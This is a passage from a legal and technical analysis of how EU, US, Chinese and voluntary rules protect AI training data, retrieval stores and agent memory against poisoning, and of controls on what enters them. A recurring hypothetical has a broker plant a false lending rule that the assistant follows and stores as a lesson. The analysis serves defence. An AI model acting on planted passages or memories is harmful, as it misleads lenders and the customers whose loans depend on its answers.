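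The supplier also has a lot of discretion over logs. High-risk systems must record events automatically so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists minimum log contents for the biometric systems but not for a credit assistant, so the supplier decides whether the log shows which passages the assistant retrieved and what it wrote to memory. Without those entries, nobody could trace the bad loans to the broker's sheet, so the article's purpose seems to require them. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, though a loan can take longer than six months to go bad. Lenders subject to internal-governance rules under EU financial law keep the logs with the records that law requires, and meet the Act's monitoring duty by following those rules.

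### Whether writing to memory counts as learning

Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. The credit assistant has a feedback loop because it saves its conclusions and reads them back later, but it is less clear whether the assistant is learning.

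Nolte and colleagues read the duty narrowly, as applying to online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive. This matches the Act's definition of training data, which also refers to parameters. Writing a memory does not change the parameters, so it would fall outside this reading. Nannini and colleagues similarly use "continuous learning" to mean changes to the model itself, and they discuss persistent memory separately.

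However, Article 15(4) does not mention parameters, although the legislators used that word when they defined training data. The phrase "input for future operations" describes a memory that returns to the prompt at least as well as it describes new training data. The Act's definition of an AI system also refers to "adaptiveness after deployment", which recital 12 explains as a capability for self-learning and which Nannini and colleagues take to include the accumulation of memory. An assistant that draws a general lesson from several cases and applies it for every officer has also learned in the ordinary sense of the word.

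The broad reading seems slightly better for general lessons of this kind, but it is less convincing for a stored preference, such as the report format an officer likes. The European Commission has not settled the matter. It confirms that the rules for AI systems apply to agents, but describes its regulatory thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

The answer matters less than one might expect. Nolte and colleagues note that feedback loops can also reduce the accuracy of systems that do not update their parameters, so a provider may have to address them anyway under Article 15(1), which requires appropriate accuracy throughout the system's life. The special duty also concerns "possibly biased outputs", and a rule that waives income checks for all returning customers is a systematic error but not obviously a bias in the sense of unfair treatment.

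The supplier's quarterly fine-tuning is a stronger case of continued learning, because it changes the parameters using decisions that the assistant influenced, although each version stays fixed while in use. Whether or not this counts as continued learning, every new training set must meet Article 10, which requires the supplier to examine possible biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

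Nannini and colleagues are more concerned that memory could amount to a substantial modification. This concept was developed in EU product law for separate events such as software updates, but every write to memory changes the system slightly. They argue that if a provider cannot tell whether its agent still behaves as it did in the conformity assessment, it cannot show that the agent meets the requirements on accuracy, logging and human oversight. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot lawfully be placed on the EU market. At a minimum, they want providers to take regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and policies, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, set thresholds that trigger a reassessment, and have a written procedure for deciding when a change is substantial.

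This argument is persuasive for drift that cannot be traced, but a supplier whose system logs every memory write and can restore yesterday's memory is in a much better position. Since the Omnibus, the paper's conclusion is also a prediction about the law in December 2027, although the paper presents it as current law.

### How far the general resilience duty closes the gap

The opening sentence of Article 15(5) is broader than the list of attacks that follows it. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It is not limited to training data. The broker used an unreviewed folder to change the assistant's answers, and an applicant who plants a false memory does much the same.

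Nolte and colleagues give two further reasons to include the stores. They consider the list of attacks non-exhaustive, and they conclude that a provider must assess each component of a system individually, including databases. On this view, a provider that tests its model against poisoned training files but never tests the retrieval store has completed only part of the required assessment.

They also propose a test for the "AI-specific vulnerabilities" that the article mentions but the Act does not define. Under this test, a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a program that follows fixed, human-written rules would remove it. The test gives no clear answer for the broker's sheet. A program with fixed lending rules would never read the sheet, so the vulnerability would disappear. But an ordinary search page also follows fixed rules, and it would still show the sheet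 to the officer, who might believe it. The search-page comparison does little to help the supplier, because the article's opening sentence covers system vulnerabilities of any kind.

The list also includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act explains in brackets as "adversarial examples or model evasion". The terms in brackets are technical and may exclude the broker's paragraph, even though the wider phrase seems to describe it. The draft European cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, such as noise that makes a system misclassify an image. The broker's paragraph is an ordinary English sentence, so it seems not to fit that definition. It could count as model evasion, which the draft defines more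 loosely as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. But the *model* arguably made no mistake, since it answered faithfully from the passages in its prompt. A regulator would have a stronger case under the opening sentence.

The restriction to "unauthorised third parties" is a more serious limitation. The lender's own staff are not third parties, so the opening sentence does not cover a credit manager who deliberately adds a false rule. The words on training-data poisoning have no such restriction, so the supplier must arguably protect the loan files against insiders too. The broker is a harder case. The lender had authorised brokers to upload product sheets, so a supplier could argue that nobody unauthorised was involved, but permission to upload a sheet probably does not include permission to change lending decisions. The draft standard defines cybersecurity with a phrase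 from the Act's recitals, "malicious third parties", which would include the broker whatever permissions the lender had granted, but would still exclude the staff.

Honest mistakes fall under Article 15(4), which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Nolte and colleagues criticise this split between accidental and deliberate causes, since the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both. They add that the duty on accidents is worded more strictly, and that only this duty mentions organisational measures alongside technical ones. If an employee mistypes the income rule in a retrieval store, the assistant should have been as resilient as possible, but if the broker plants the same sentence, it need only have been resilient to a degree that suits the circumstances and the risks. Nobody can tell from the sentence which duty applies, so a supplier would do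 best to design for the stricter one.

Article 15 is also a duty on the supplier, while the lender runs the folder. The supplier can build an approval step into the upload function, but it cannot ensure that the lender's reviewers check uploads carefully.

### The draft standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general requirements into specific ones. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that follows a standard is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. Nolte and colleagues report that the Commission originally asked for the AI Act standards by 30 April 2025.

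The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The enquiry version carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. According to Nannini and colleagues, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote, aiming for late 2026. Publication alone would not create the presumption of conformity.

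The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than the Act does. Its definition covers the manipulation of training data and also "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes", where inference means running the trained model. This wording includes a false retrieved passage or a false memory that software puts into the prompt. However, the draft's scope clause repeats the Act's narrower phrase about the training dataset, so it is debatable whether the standard covers these cases. A standard cannot extend the law, but the Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If the final text keeps the broad definition, a provider will find it hard to argue that protecting the retrieval store was not "appropriate".

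Each of the five steps against data poisoning has its own clause. CEN-CENELEC define detection as identifying actual or attempted attacks, which can happen during training, deployment or operation. Control means limiting the consequences over time, for example by keeping an attack from spreading or recurring. For the broker's sheet, the five steps could look like this:

- Prevent: a credit-policy reviewer approves each sheet before indexing.
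- Detect: software flags a lending rule in a document that should contain only product terms.
- Respond: the lender takes the passage out of the index.
- Resolve: someone corrects the lessons and reviews the loans that relied on it.
- Control: the assistant can never waive a check on the strength of a single document.

The draft has a clause on testing resistance to poisoning, separate from its clauses on adversarial examples, confidentiality and red-teaming (simulated attacks by a team). It also provides for acceptance criteria and points in the life cycle that trigger tests. Whether a supplier has to include the retrieval store in its poisoning tests will depend largely on which definition remains in the final version.

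A provider that follows the standard may still replace techniques that are not reasonably attainable with other measures, if it justifies them in the technical documentation. The standard also excludes conventional cybersecurity, including access controls such as the permissions on the broker's folder. A supplier could therefore comply without addressing the broker's route into the store, which would be left to other rules.

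Under a paragraph that the Omnibus added to Article 42, a system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Nannini and colleagues find that the general standards planned for that law cover matters such as authentication and vulnerability handling, but not data poisoning. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union limit this treatment to requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers, so a buyer should check whether the declaration mentions poisoning.

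The dataset standard, prEN 18284, is less advanced. It is meant to support Article 10 and covers training, validation and testing data, while a separate standard, prEN 18283, covers bias. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues described prEN 18284 as a working draft that had not reached public enquiry and was unfinished in significant parts, particularly on Article 10(5), which allowed the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias. The Omnibus has since replaced that paragraph with a wider version in a new Article 4a, so the committee will have to adapt its text. Since the standard follows Article 10, it will probably not cover live retrieval stores or agent memory.

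### Personal data and financial firms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to any of the three stores that contain personal data, whether or not the system is high-risk. Under Article 5(1)(d), personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 5(1)(f) requires appropriate security, including protection against unauthorised or unlawful processing and accidental loss or damage. Article 32 requires both the controller, who decides why and how to process the data, and any processor working on the controller's behalf to take technical and organisational measures that suit the risk, and it specifically mentions the ongoing integrity of processing systems. These duties apply whether or not a model learns from the data, and they have no exception for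 staff.

The loan files and the records of earlier cases contain a lot of personal data, but the policy library contains very little. Neither the broker's paragraph nor the general lesson about returning customers is about an identifiable person. The assistant's record that a particular customer needed no income check is personal data, and it is wrong. The accuracy duty therefore obliges the lender to correct the individual records but not the rule that keeps producing them. Article 32 might cover the rule as well, because the library is part of the system that processes people's applications, and a false rule in it corrupts that processing.

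In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority published a guide to agents under the GDPR, the first such guidance from an EU supervisory authority, according to Nannini and colleagues. The authority wants agent memory divided by user and by processing activity, with strict retention periods and technical means for erasure. The lender's plan to share lessons among all its officers could conflict with this if a lesson still contains customer details. The authority also warns against letting an agent combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action affecting individuals without human oversight. The credit assistant already has the first two, and it avoids the third only as long as the officers actually make the decisions themselves.

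Banks and many other financial firms are also subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires them to manage risks in their information systems, test their resilience and oversee their technology suppliers. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's provider may count as one of these suppliers. Article 9 of DORA calls for high standards of integrity and authenticity for all of a firm's data, not only personal data or training data. For a lender within DORA's scope, this is probably the clearest duty now in force to protect a policy library.

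### Duties by store

The credit assistant's AI Act duties begin on 2 December 2027, but the GDPR and DORA already apply to it.

| Duty | Who owes it | Training data | Retrieval store | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality and governance (AI Act, Article 10) | Supplier | Yes | Probably not, except copies used for training, tuning or testing | Probably not, unless records enter a training set |
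| Feedback loops (Article 15(4)) | Supplier | Probably, given the quarterly fine-tuning | Only if the assistant's own output ends up there | Arguably, for general lessons |
| Resilience against unauthorised third parties (Article 15(5)) | Supplier | Yes | Yes, probably including the broker, but not staff | Yes, but not against staff |
| Measures against data poisoning (Article 15(5)) | Supplier | Yes | Not in the Act's wording, but within the draft standard's definition | Same as for the retrieval store |
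| Relevant and representative input data (Article 26(4)) | Lender | No | Yes, for retrieved passages, but with no mention of errors | Probably, for records read into the prompt, to the extent the lender controls them |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 26(6)) | Supplier builds, lender keeps | No, because the logs record the system in use | Yes, but the supplier chooses the details | Yes, but the supplier chooses the details |
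| Accuracy and security of personal data (GDPR) | Controller; processors for security | Yes | Little to correct, but the security duty may apply | Yes for individual records, probably not for general lessons |
| Integrity of a financial firm's data (DORA) | Lender, if within scope | Indirectly, through oversight of the supplier | Yes | Yes |

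## Rules and official guidance outside EU law

Outside the EU, the most precise integrity requirements are in record-keeping laws that do not mention AI. These laws bind organisations such as hospitals, securities firms and drug manufacturers, and an inspector can check much of what the laws require. Official guidance on AI data is more ambitious, but it is mostly voluntary and focuses on training data.

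To see when the older laws would apply, suppose the supplier adapts its credit assistant for an American hospital, a securities firm and a drug manufacturer. Each customer gets a fine-tuned model, a searchable library and an agent memory. Each also has someone who, like the broker, can slip a false exception into the library.

### Patient data

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, binds healthcare providers, health plans and the contractors who handle patient data for them. The rule defines integrity to mean that data "have not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner", according to *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online version of federal regulations. It requires them to have policies and procedures that protect electronic patient data "from improper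 alteration or destruction" (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*).

Neither passage mentions additions. Adding a false note to a patient's file arguably alters the file, but adding a false document to a library does not alter the existing documents. The access rule is more helpful, because the hospital may allow access only to people and "software programs" that have access rights, and access includes the ability to write. An agent that saves notes about patients therefore needs its own authorisation. The hospital must also record and examine activity in systems that contain or use patient data.

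The rule covers all electronic patient data that the hospital creates, receives, maintains or transmits, so it covers a memory of a patient's allergies. According to Bradley's *AI Meets HIPAA Security*, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has confirmed that the rule also covers patient data in AI training sets. But a library of dosing guidelines contains no patient data, so the integrity duty does not protect it, even if many prescriptions depend on it. The GDPR leaves much the same gap for the lender's policy library.

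The rule also requires little evidence of data integrity. The hospital must analyse its risks and regularly review its logs, but a mechanism for detecting unauthorised changes is only "addressable", meaning that the hospital must adopt one if that is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise it must document why not, and use an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable. An inspector might therefore have to accept a well-argued memo instead of a working hash check.

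HHS proposed a stricter version in the Federal Register (2025). Hospitals would have to deploy technical controls against improper alteration and test them at least every 12 months, whereas the current standard requires only policies and procedures. The proposal would drop the separate detection requirement, on the grounds that hardware and protocols commonly include such controls. That reasoning is weaker for AI stores, because a disk can detect a corrupted file but not a passage in the index that no longer matches the approved guideline.

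The proposed logging duty would probably matter more to the dosing library. It would require hospitals to record in real time whenever any information in the relevant systems is created, modified or deleted, including information that is not about patients. However, HHS has moved its target for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). HHS last modified the rule in 2013.

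### Securities firms' records

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, requires much firmer evidence. Its Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Under eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a firm that stores required records electronically must either keep them "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format" or keep "a complete time-stamped audit trail" of every change and deletion, with enough information to re-create the original.

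The rule allowed only unalterable storage until the SEC amended it in October 2022. The Commission added the audit-trail option so that firms could keep records in their ordinary business systems, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023).

An examiner can test an audit trail without knowing anything about AI by picking a record that someone changed last month and asking for the original and every later version. The firm fails if it can't produce them. Its system must also automatically verify that its storage processes are complete and accurate. The firm must have a backup or other redundancy and be ready to produce any record immediately.

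"Accurate" here describes the storage process rather than the content, so a compliant system will preserve a false rule unchanged. If the firm must keep the record containing that rule in unalterable storage, it has to leave the rule in the archive until the retention period ends and remove it only from the copy that the assistant searches.

Whether the rule covers an AI store depends on what the store contains. Broker-dealers must keep business communications, including internal memoranda, for at least three years. They must also keep their compliance and procedures manuals, with every update, until three years after they stop using them. A firm may well load such a manual into a retrieval store, but it can satisfy the rule by preserving the manual in a separate archive, and the rule does not require the index to match that archive. Someone could therefore alter the assistant's answers by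 changing only the indexed passages, without changing a regulated record. The same applies to copies the supplier uses for training.

Messages that the assistant sends to customers on the firm's behalf are fairly clearly communications. A note in its memory is harder to classify, because it resembles an internal memorandum but only the assistant will read it. If the firm keeps a required record only in that memory, the memory must meet the storage standard. Even then, the audit trail must identify the "individual" who made a change only "if applicable". A firm could argue that no individual wrote a note that the assistant saved on its own, and the trail would then omit the note's source, which is what an investigator most needs to know.

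The SEC may soon narrow the rule's scope. Firms must keep communications that relate to their "business as such", a phrase the rule has left undefined since 1961. Regulators have imposed over $1.1 billion in penalties since 2022 on firms that failed to preserve business messages, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). The SEC now lists this part of the rule for a "deregulatory" amendment and has scheduled an October 2026 proposal to clarify or remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). A narrower definition could release firms from keeping some of the messages and notes that their agents write.

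### Drug manufacturers' records

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets its requirements for electronic records and signatures in Part 11 of its regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*. The definition of an electronic record there is broad enough to cover a training file, an indexed passage or a saved memory. But Part 11 applies only to records that other FDA regulations require or that companies submit to the agency under the main food, drug and public-health statutes.

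For example, FDA regulations require drug manufacturers to record their investigations of failed batches. If a manufacturer keeps those records in the assistant's memory, Part 11 applies to them. Part 11 would not apply to a library of background reading. It would apply to training data if the files were themselves required records, or if the manufacturer had to submit the dataset to the FDA.

Where Part 11 applies, the system must generate a secure, time-stamped audit trail, and changes to a record "shall not obscure previously recorded information". A nightly clean-up that merges an agent's memories would therefore have to keep the originals and record each merge.

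Part 11 also requires companies to validate their systems for accuracy, reliability and "consistent intended performance", and for the ability to detect "invalid or altered records". The word "invalid" goes further than the health and securities rules, but Part 11 does not define it. It could cover only records in the wrong format, or also well-formed records with false content. Consistent performance is hard to demonstrate when a language model writes the records, because it may summarise the same conversation differently on different days.

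In its guidance, the FDA acknowledges concerns that some readings of Part 11, particularly of its validation and audit-trail requirements, would raise costs and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health. Since 2003, the agency has said it will use its discretion in enforcing those two requirements, although companies must still follow the underlying record-keeping regulations. The version of Part 11 current in August 2026 shows no amendment after 2023.

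### Government guidance on AI data and agents

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It uses a wider definition of integrity from the US intelligence community, under which data are trustworthy because of their provenance and because they follow "all business rules" about how they relate to other data. The broker's paragraph arguably lacks integrity under that definition because it contradicts the lender's approved policy.

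The guidance is not binding. In CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the agency merely encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review it. A buyer can make parts of it binding by copying them into a contract, and several are specific enough for that:

- The organisation keeps a cryptographically signed, append-only record of where data came from and how they changed.
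- Someone signs the original data, and whoever revises them signs the revision.
- Every lasting change becomes a new entry, with the change documented.
- The developer verifies the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer aborts the run and audits the whole database.

Under the last of these, a training run might stop if a contractor had changed a hundred loan files the night before, provided that the check covered the files' current contents. But the agencies recommend signatures only for data used in training and other processes that "affect model parameters", so this recommendation doesn't cover the retrieval store or agent memory. Their more general advice on provenance, hashes and access control also covers data used to operate a system. An operator can apply that advice to passages and memories, but will have to work out the details without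 further guidance from the agencies.

Many public datasets of web content are lists of links, some of which point to expired domains. An attacker can often buy enough of those domains for an effective attack for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. If a curator publishes a hash of every item, later users can detect a substitution. A fresh crawl of the web has no curated original to compare against, so the agencies call filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and consider it impractical to prescribe precise methods.

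Instead, the agencies suggest that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate from dataset and model suppliers that their products are free from *known* compromised data. They also say that suppliers should ideally describe their filtering and provide evidence, such as test results, that it works. A buyer should ask for this evidence too, because a supplier who never checked for compromised data could truthfully sign the certificate.

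Some of their advice on recognising an attack works poorly for the stores. They suggest that slow changes in performance probably indicate data drift, in which a system's inputs gradually move away from its training data, while abrupt and dramatic changes suggest an attack. The broker's attack might go unnoticed because it affected only one kind of question. If someone did notice it, it would look like drift, because the assistant's false lesson formed over several cases.

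A second joint document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, followed on 1 May 2026. CISA (2026) announced it with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it is the five countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents. TechInformed reports that the document recognises agents' reliance on memory and outside data sources. The document groups the risks under five headings: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Memory poisoning is not one of them, so an organisation that uses the headings as a checklist should add it.

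### Classifications and a baseline standard

NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning is also voluntary, but it influences how companies word contracts and tests. It uses "data poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls part of the training data. It covers poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base separately, under indirect prompt injection. A contract should therefore name each store the supplier must test. If it only requires tests against data poisoning "as defined by NIST", the supplier could test the 50,000 loan files and ignore the 200,000 passages.

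In August 2025, NIST proposed sets of security controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, it asked companies and researchers for information on how to secure agents. Neither step created a duty for anyone outside government.

The sixth entry in OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in 2026 is "Memory & Context Poisoning". It covers both saved memories and the collections that agents search, which most official documents neglect. Its recommendations include checking what an agent writes to memory, keeping different users' memories apart and preventing the agent from automatically trusting its own output. The last measure would have stopped the credit assistant from turning its own bad approvals into a general lesson. OWASP cannot enforce its list, and the entry does not define what counts as compliance, so two suppliers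 could both claim to follow it with very different controls.

The European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI systems, in December 2025. It is voluntary, meant for use worldwide, and complements the AI Act's requirements. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary for software designers, the standard has 13 principles covering AI systems from design to decommissioning. They include audit trails for models, datasets and prompts, version control with cryptographic authentication, and recovery plans for attacks specific to AI. The standard also assigns responsibilities to developers, system operators and "data custodians", which would help in cases like the credit assistant, where different parties control different stores.

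In arc42's summary, data poisoning again means manipulating training data. The audit trail for prompts might fill some of the gap if it covers the full text that the software assembles for each question, since that would show every passage and memory the model read. A trail that covers only the developer's fixed instructions would show neither. A buyer who relies on the standard should ask the supplier which of these the trail records. arc42 also lists a forthcoming ETSI companion report on generative AI.

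### Illinois and China

Some newer statutes protect the model but not the data. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the Act requires developers of large frontier models to protect model weights (the model's internal parameters) against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The duty Nee describes does not cover training data, retrieval stores or agent memory.

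Protecting weights from tampering would not help against poisoned training data. If the false loan files are in the set when training starts, the developer's own program produces the resulting weights, so they will pass any later check for unauthorised changes. The credit assistant's supplier would probably fall outside the Act anyway, because it fine-tunes another company's model rather than developing a frontier model.

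China regulates training data directly. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Article 7 requires them to use data from lawful sources and to take effective measures to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Article 8 requires clear labelling rules and spot checks on whether labels are correct. The Interim Measures do not apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so an assistant for a lender's own officers would probably be exempt.

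In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set numerical thresholds for these duties in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A developer should not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers should read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass. Two national standards, both formally voluntary, took effect in November 2025. GB/T 45654-2025 covers the same subject, and GB/T 45652-2025 covers the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data.

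Numbers like these make compliance easy to check, but they offer little protection against poisoning. If the contractor's hundred false files were among the lender's 50,000, a random sample of 4,000 would contain about eight of them. Even if the reviewers recognised all eight, the set would pass, because the standard allows 160 failures in a sample of that size. The reviewers would also be looking for illegal and harmful content, which does not include an ordinary loan file with the wrong decision.

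### Comparison

Of these instruments, the three US record-keeping rules are the only binding ones that can cover a retrieval store or agent memory. Whether each rule applies depends on what the store or memory contains.

| Instrument | Binding on whom | Training data | Retrieval store | Agent memory | Evidence required | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Healthcare providers, health plans and their contractors | If it contains patient data | If it contains patient data | If it contains patient data | Risk analysis, policies, activity records; change detection or a documented reason for its absence | Final action on stricter rules moved to July 2027 |
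| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Only if it is the firm's preserved copy of required records | Same | Same | Unalterable storage, or an audit trail that can re-create the original | SEC plans to narrow the duty to keep communications |
| FDA Part 11 | Companies with records that the FDA requires or receives | If it consists of such records | Same | Same | Validation and an audit trail that preserves earlier entries | No amendment by August |
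| Joint guidance on AI data (2025) | Nobody | Yes, in detail | General advice only | General advice only | Suggests signatures, hashes, a change record and supplier certificates | Still voluntary |
| Joint guidance on agents (2026) | Nobody | Not its focus | As a data source for agents | As part of an agent | None that anyone must produce | New in May |
| NIST's classification | Nobody | Yes, as data poisoning | Yes, under indirect prompt injection | Related work on agents under way | None | Request for information on agents in January |
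| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it | Yes | Perhaps, through records of prompts | Perhaps, through records of prompts | Audit trails, version control and authentication | Report on generative AI forthcoming |
| OWASP's sixth agentic risk | Nobody | Not its focus | Yes | Yes | None; it recommends controls | Current list |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Developers of large frontier models | No duty in Nee's account | No duty in Nee's account | No duty in Nee's account | Safeguards for model weights | Signed in July, effective January 2027 |
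| China's Interim Measures and standards | Providers of public generative AI services; the standards are voluntary | Yes | Not in the training-data provisions | Not in the training-data provisions | Lawful sources and label checks; sampling under the standards | National standards in effect since November 2025 |

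## Controlling and recording what enters a store

Even where a law covers a retrieval store, the lender must decide who may put a document there and what happens before the assistant can read it. Researchers have given this stage little attention. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 42 start by planting something in the stored knowledge, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers mainly protect that knowledge. Two of those four trace a bad answer back to its passages afterwards, and only D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers act when a document is admitted. The survey counts each paper once, under its main mechanism, and stops at April 2026, so the true number of such defences is probably somewhat higher. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences into retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback, with no category for admission.

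Most of the usable techniques come from software distribution, where companies have long had to prove that an update is genuine.

### Listing the write paths and granting rights

A control on the upload folder does nothing about an administrator who writes straight to the database. The lender should therefore begin with every account and program that can write to the store, and not with the route that documents are supposed to take. For the credit assistant, the list would include at least these paths:

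- Training data: officers' recorded decisions, labelling staff, the scripts that clean the files, and any dataset that the supplier downloads.
- Retrieval store: new uploads, edits to documents already in the index, direct database writes, restored backups, and jobs that rebuild the index.
- Agent memory: the agent's own four write channels, the developer's direct submissions, and the clean-up job that merges old records.

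If the list misses a path, some entries will have no admission record, so a nightly job should compare the store with the records. Even a few such entries matter. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a design for government RAG systems, cites an attack in which five texts were enough in a store of millions. Patil also argues that attack success falls in proportion to the share of documents with valid signatures. By that reasoning, if 99% of the lender's passages had valid signatures, an attack that normally works 90% of the time would succeed at most 0.9% of the time. That limit seems wrong for an attacker who can still write to the other 1%, which is 2,000 passages.

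The simplest permission scheme lets each account either write or not write. It is easy to administer, but it treats adding a product sheet the same as changing the income policy. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes a finer scheme for "knowledge packs", signed bundles that update RAG systems on devices without a network connection. One key is enough to add a passage, but changing an existing passage requires signatures from several editors. Patil's results support taking extra care with edits, since insiders who changed an existing document in place succeeded in 17.5% of attempts, even with all of RAGShield's defences running.

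However, the broker added a sheet without changing anything, so the lender must also divide rights by subject. The assistant's account should be able to propose a memory but not admit one that affects other officers. The lender can check whether the system enforces these rights by trying uploads that should fail and by searching the log for people who approved their own submissions.

### Grading sources and holding new entries

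Patil grades sources on a scale from 1.0 for statutes and official regulations down to 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unsigned or unknown material. The search then multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by its grade $\tau$:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} \times \tau^{\alpha}$$

The operator chooses $\alpha$, and a higher value gives the grade more weight. With $\alpha = 1$, a broker's paragraph with similarity 0.92 and grade 0.3 scores 0.276, while the genuine policy with similarity 0.84 and grade 1.0 scores 0.84. The policy now ranks first, but the broker's paragraph may still be among the ten passages in the prompt if the library has little else on the subject. A minimum grade is stricter. Patil requires at least 0.6 for financial questions, which would exclude the broker's entire sheet, including the product terms that officers need.

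Both methods grade the source as a whole. Grading each source by subject would probably work better, because a broker may be reliable on product terms but unreliable on income checks. Officers will complain that answers lack ordinary product details if the grades are too strict, and low-graded sheets will appear as citations in lending decisions if they are too loose.

New entries should then wait in a holding area, as under the Clark-Wilson model. Human review is the obvious choice for lending rules, but reviewing the existing 200,000 passages at two minutes each would take more than 6,600 hours. The lender could realistically review only new and changed documents, plus the old ones on sensitive subjects. Reviewers should also read the extracted text, because a PDF can contain words that are invisible to people but reach the model. RAGShield strips invisible characters and hidden layers,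 flags a document if they make up more than 5% of it, and blocks it above 20%.

A panel is harder to fool or bribe than one reviewer. Andersen, Avalos and colleagues' *D-RAG* has subject experts vote on each proposed document and requires 70% to approve it. The system then records hashes of the document and its sources on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many parties hold. The cryptography for proposing and voting took less than 0.6 seconds with up to 100 members, not counting the experts' reading time. Answering a question was much slower because several participants each retrieve and rank documents. It took about two minutes with 20 participants and five with 100 when they worked one after another, though working in parallel would shorten this. The experiments did not include a poisoning attack, so they don't show whether the voting keeps false documents out.

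D-RAG also hides who proposed a document, to keep reviewers from favouring their friends. That makes sense for scientific papers, but it seems a poor choice for a lender, because if the broker's sheet turned out to be false, nobody could look up what else that broker had submitted.

Software can screen far more documents than people can. RAGShield compares each new document with the trusted ones and flags a possible contradiction if it is similar, but not nearly identical, to one of them. When this check and two related ones were added to signatures, none of the main attacks succeeded, including those by insiders who knew the defence. But the test store held only 500 passages, and the similarity range that triggers the flag (0.55 to 0.92) indicates a shared topic more than a disagreement. An honest update to the income policy would often fall in the same range. The flag is therefore better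 for selecting documents for human review than for rejecting them automatically. It also needs a clean store to compare against, because attack success rose from zero to 5.7% when 5% of the documents were already poisoned.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines screening at admission with checks at retrieval and generation. Together they cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1% on 100 questions, against an attacker who did not adapt to the defence. This result does not isolate the effect of admission screening.

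Review tends to fail without anyone noticing, because tired reviewers approve everything. The lender can test for this by occasionally submitting a sheet with a planted false rule and checking whether anyone stops it.

### The provenance record

Each admitted entry needs a record that stays with it. The table shows what the record could contain for a broker's sheet and for a general lesson in the assistant's memory.

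| Field | Product sheet | Lesson in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The broker's account and the file's address | The assistant, for a named officer's cases |
| Time | Upload and admission | When the assistant wrote it |
| Person or process admitting it | The credit-policy reviewer | The memory service, and the officer who confirmed it |
| Transformations | Versions of the text extractor, splitter and embedding model | Version of the model and prompt that wrote the summary |
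| Parent entries | The full sheet behind each passage | The case records and the passages they relied on |
| Permitted uses | Product terms only | Suggestions to officers, never waiving a check |
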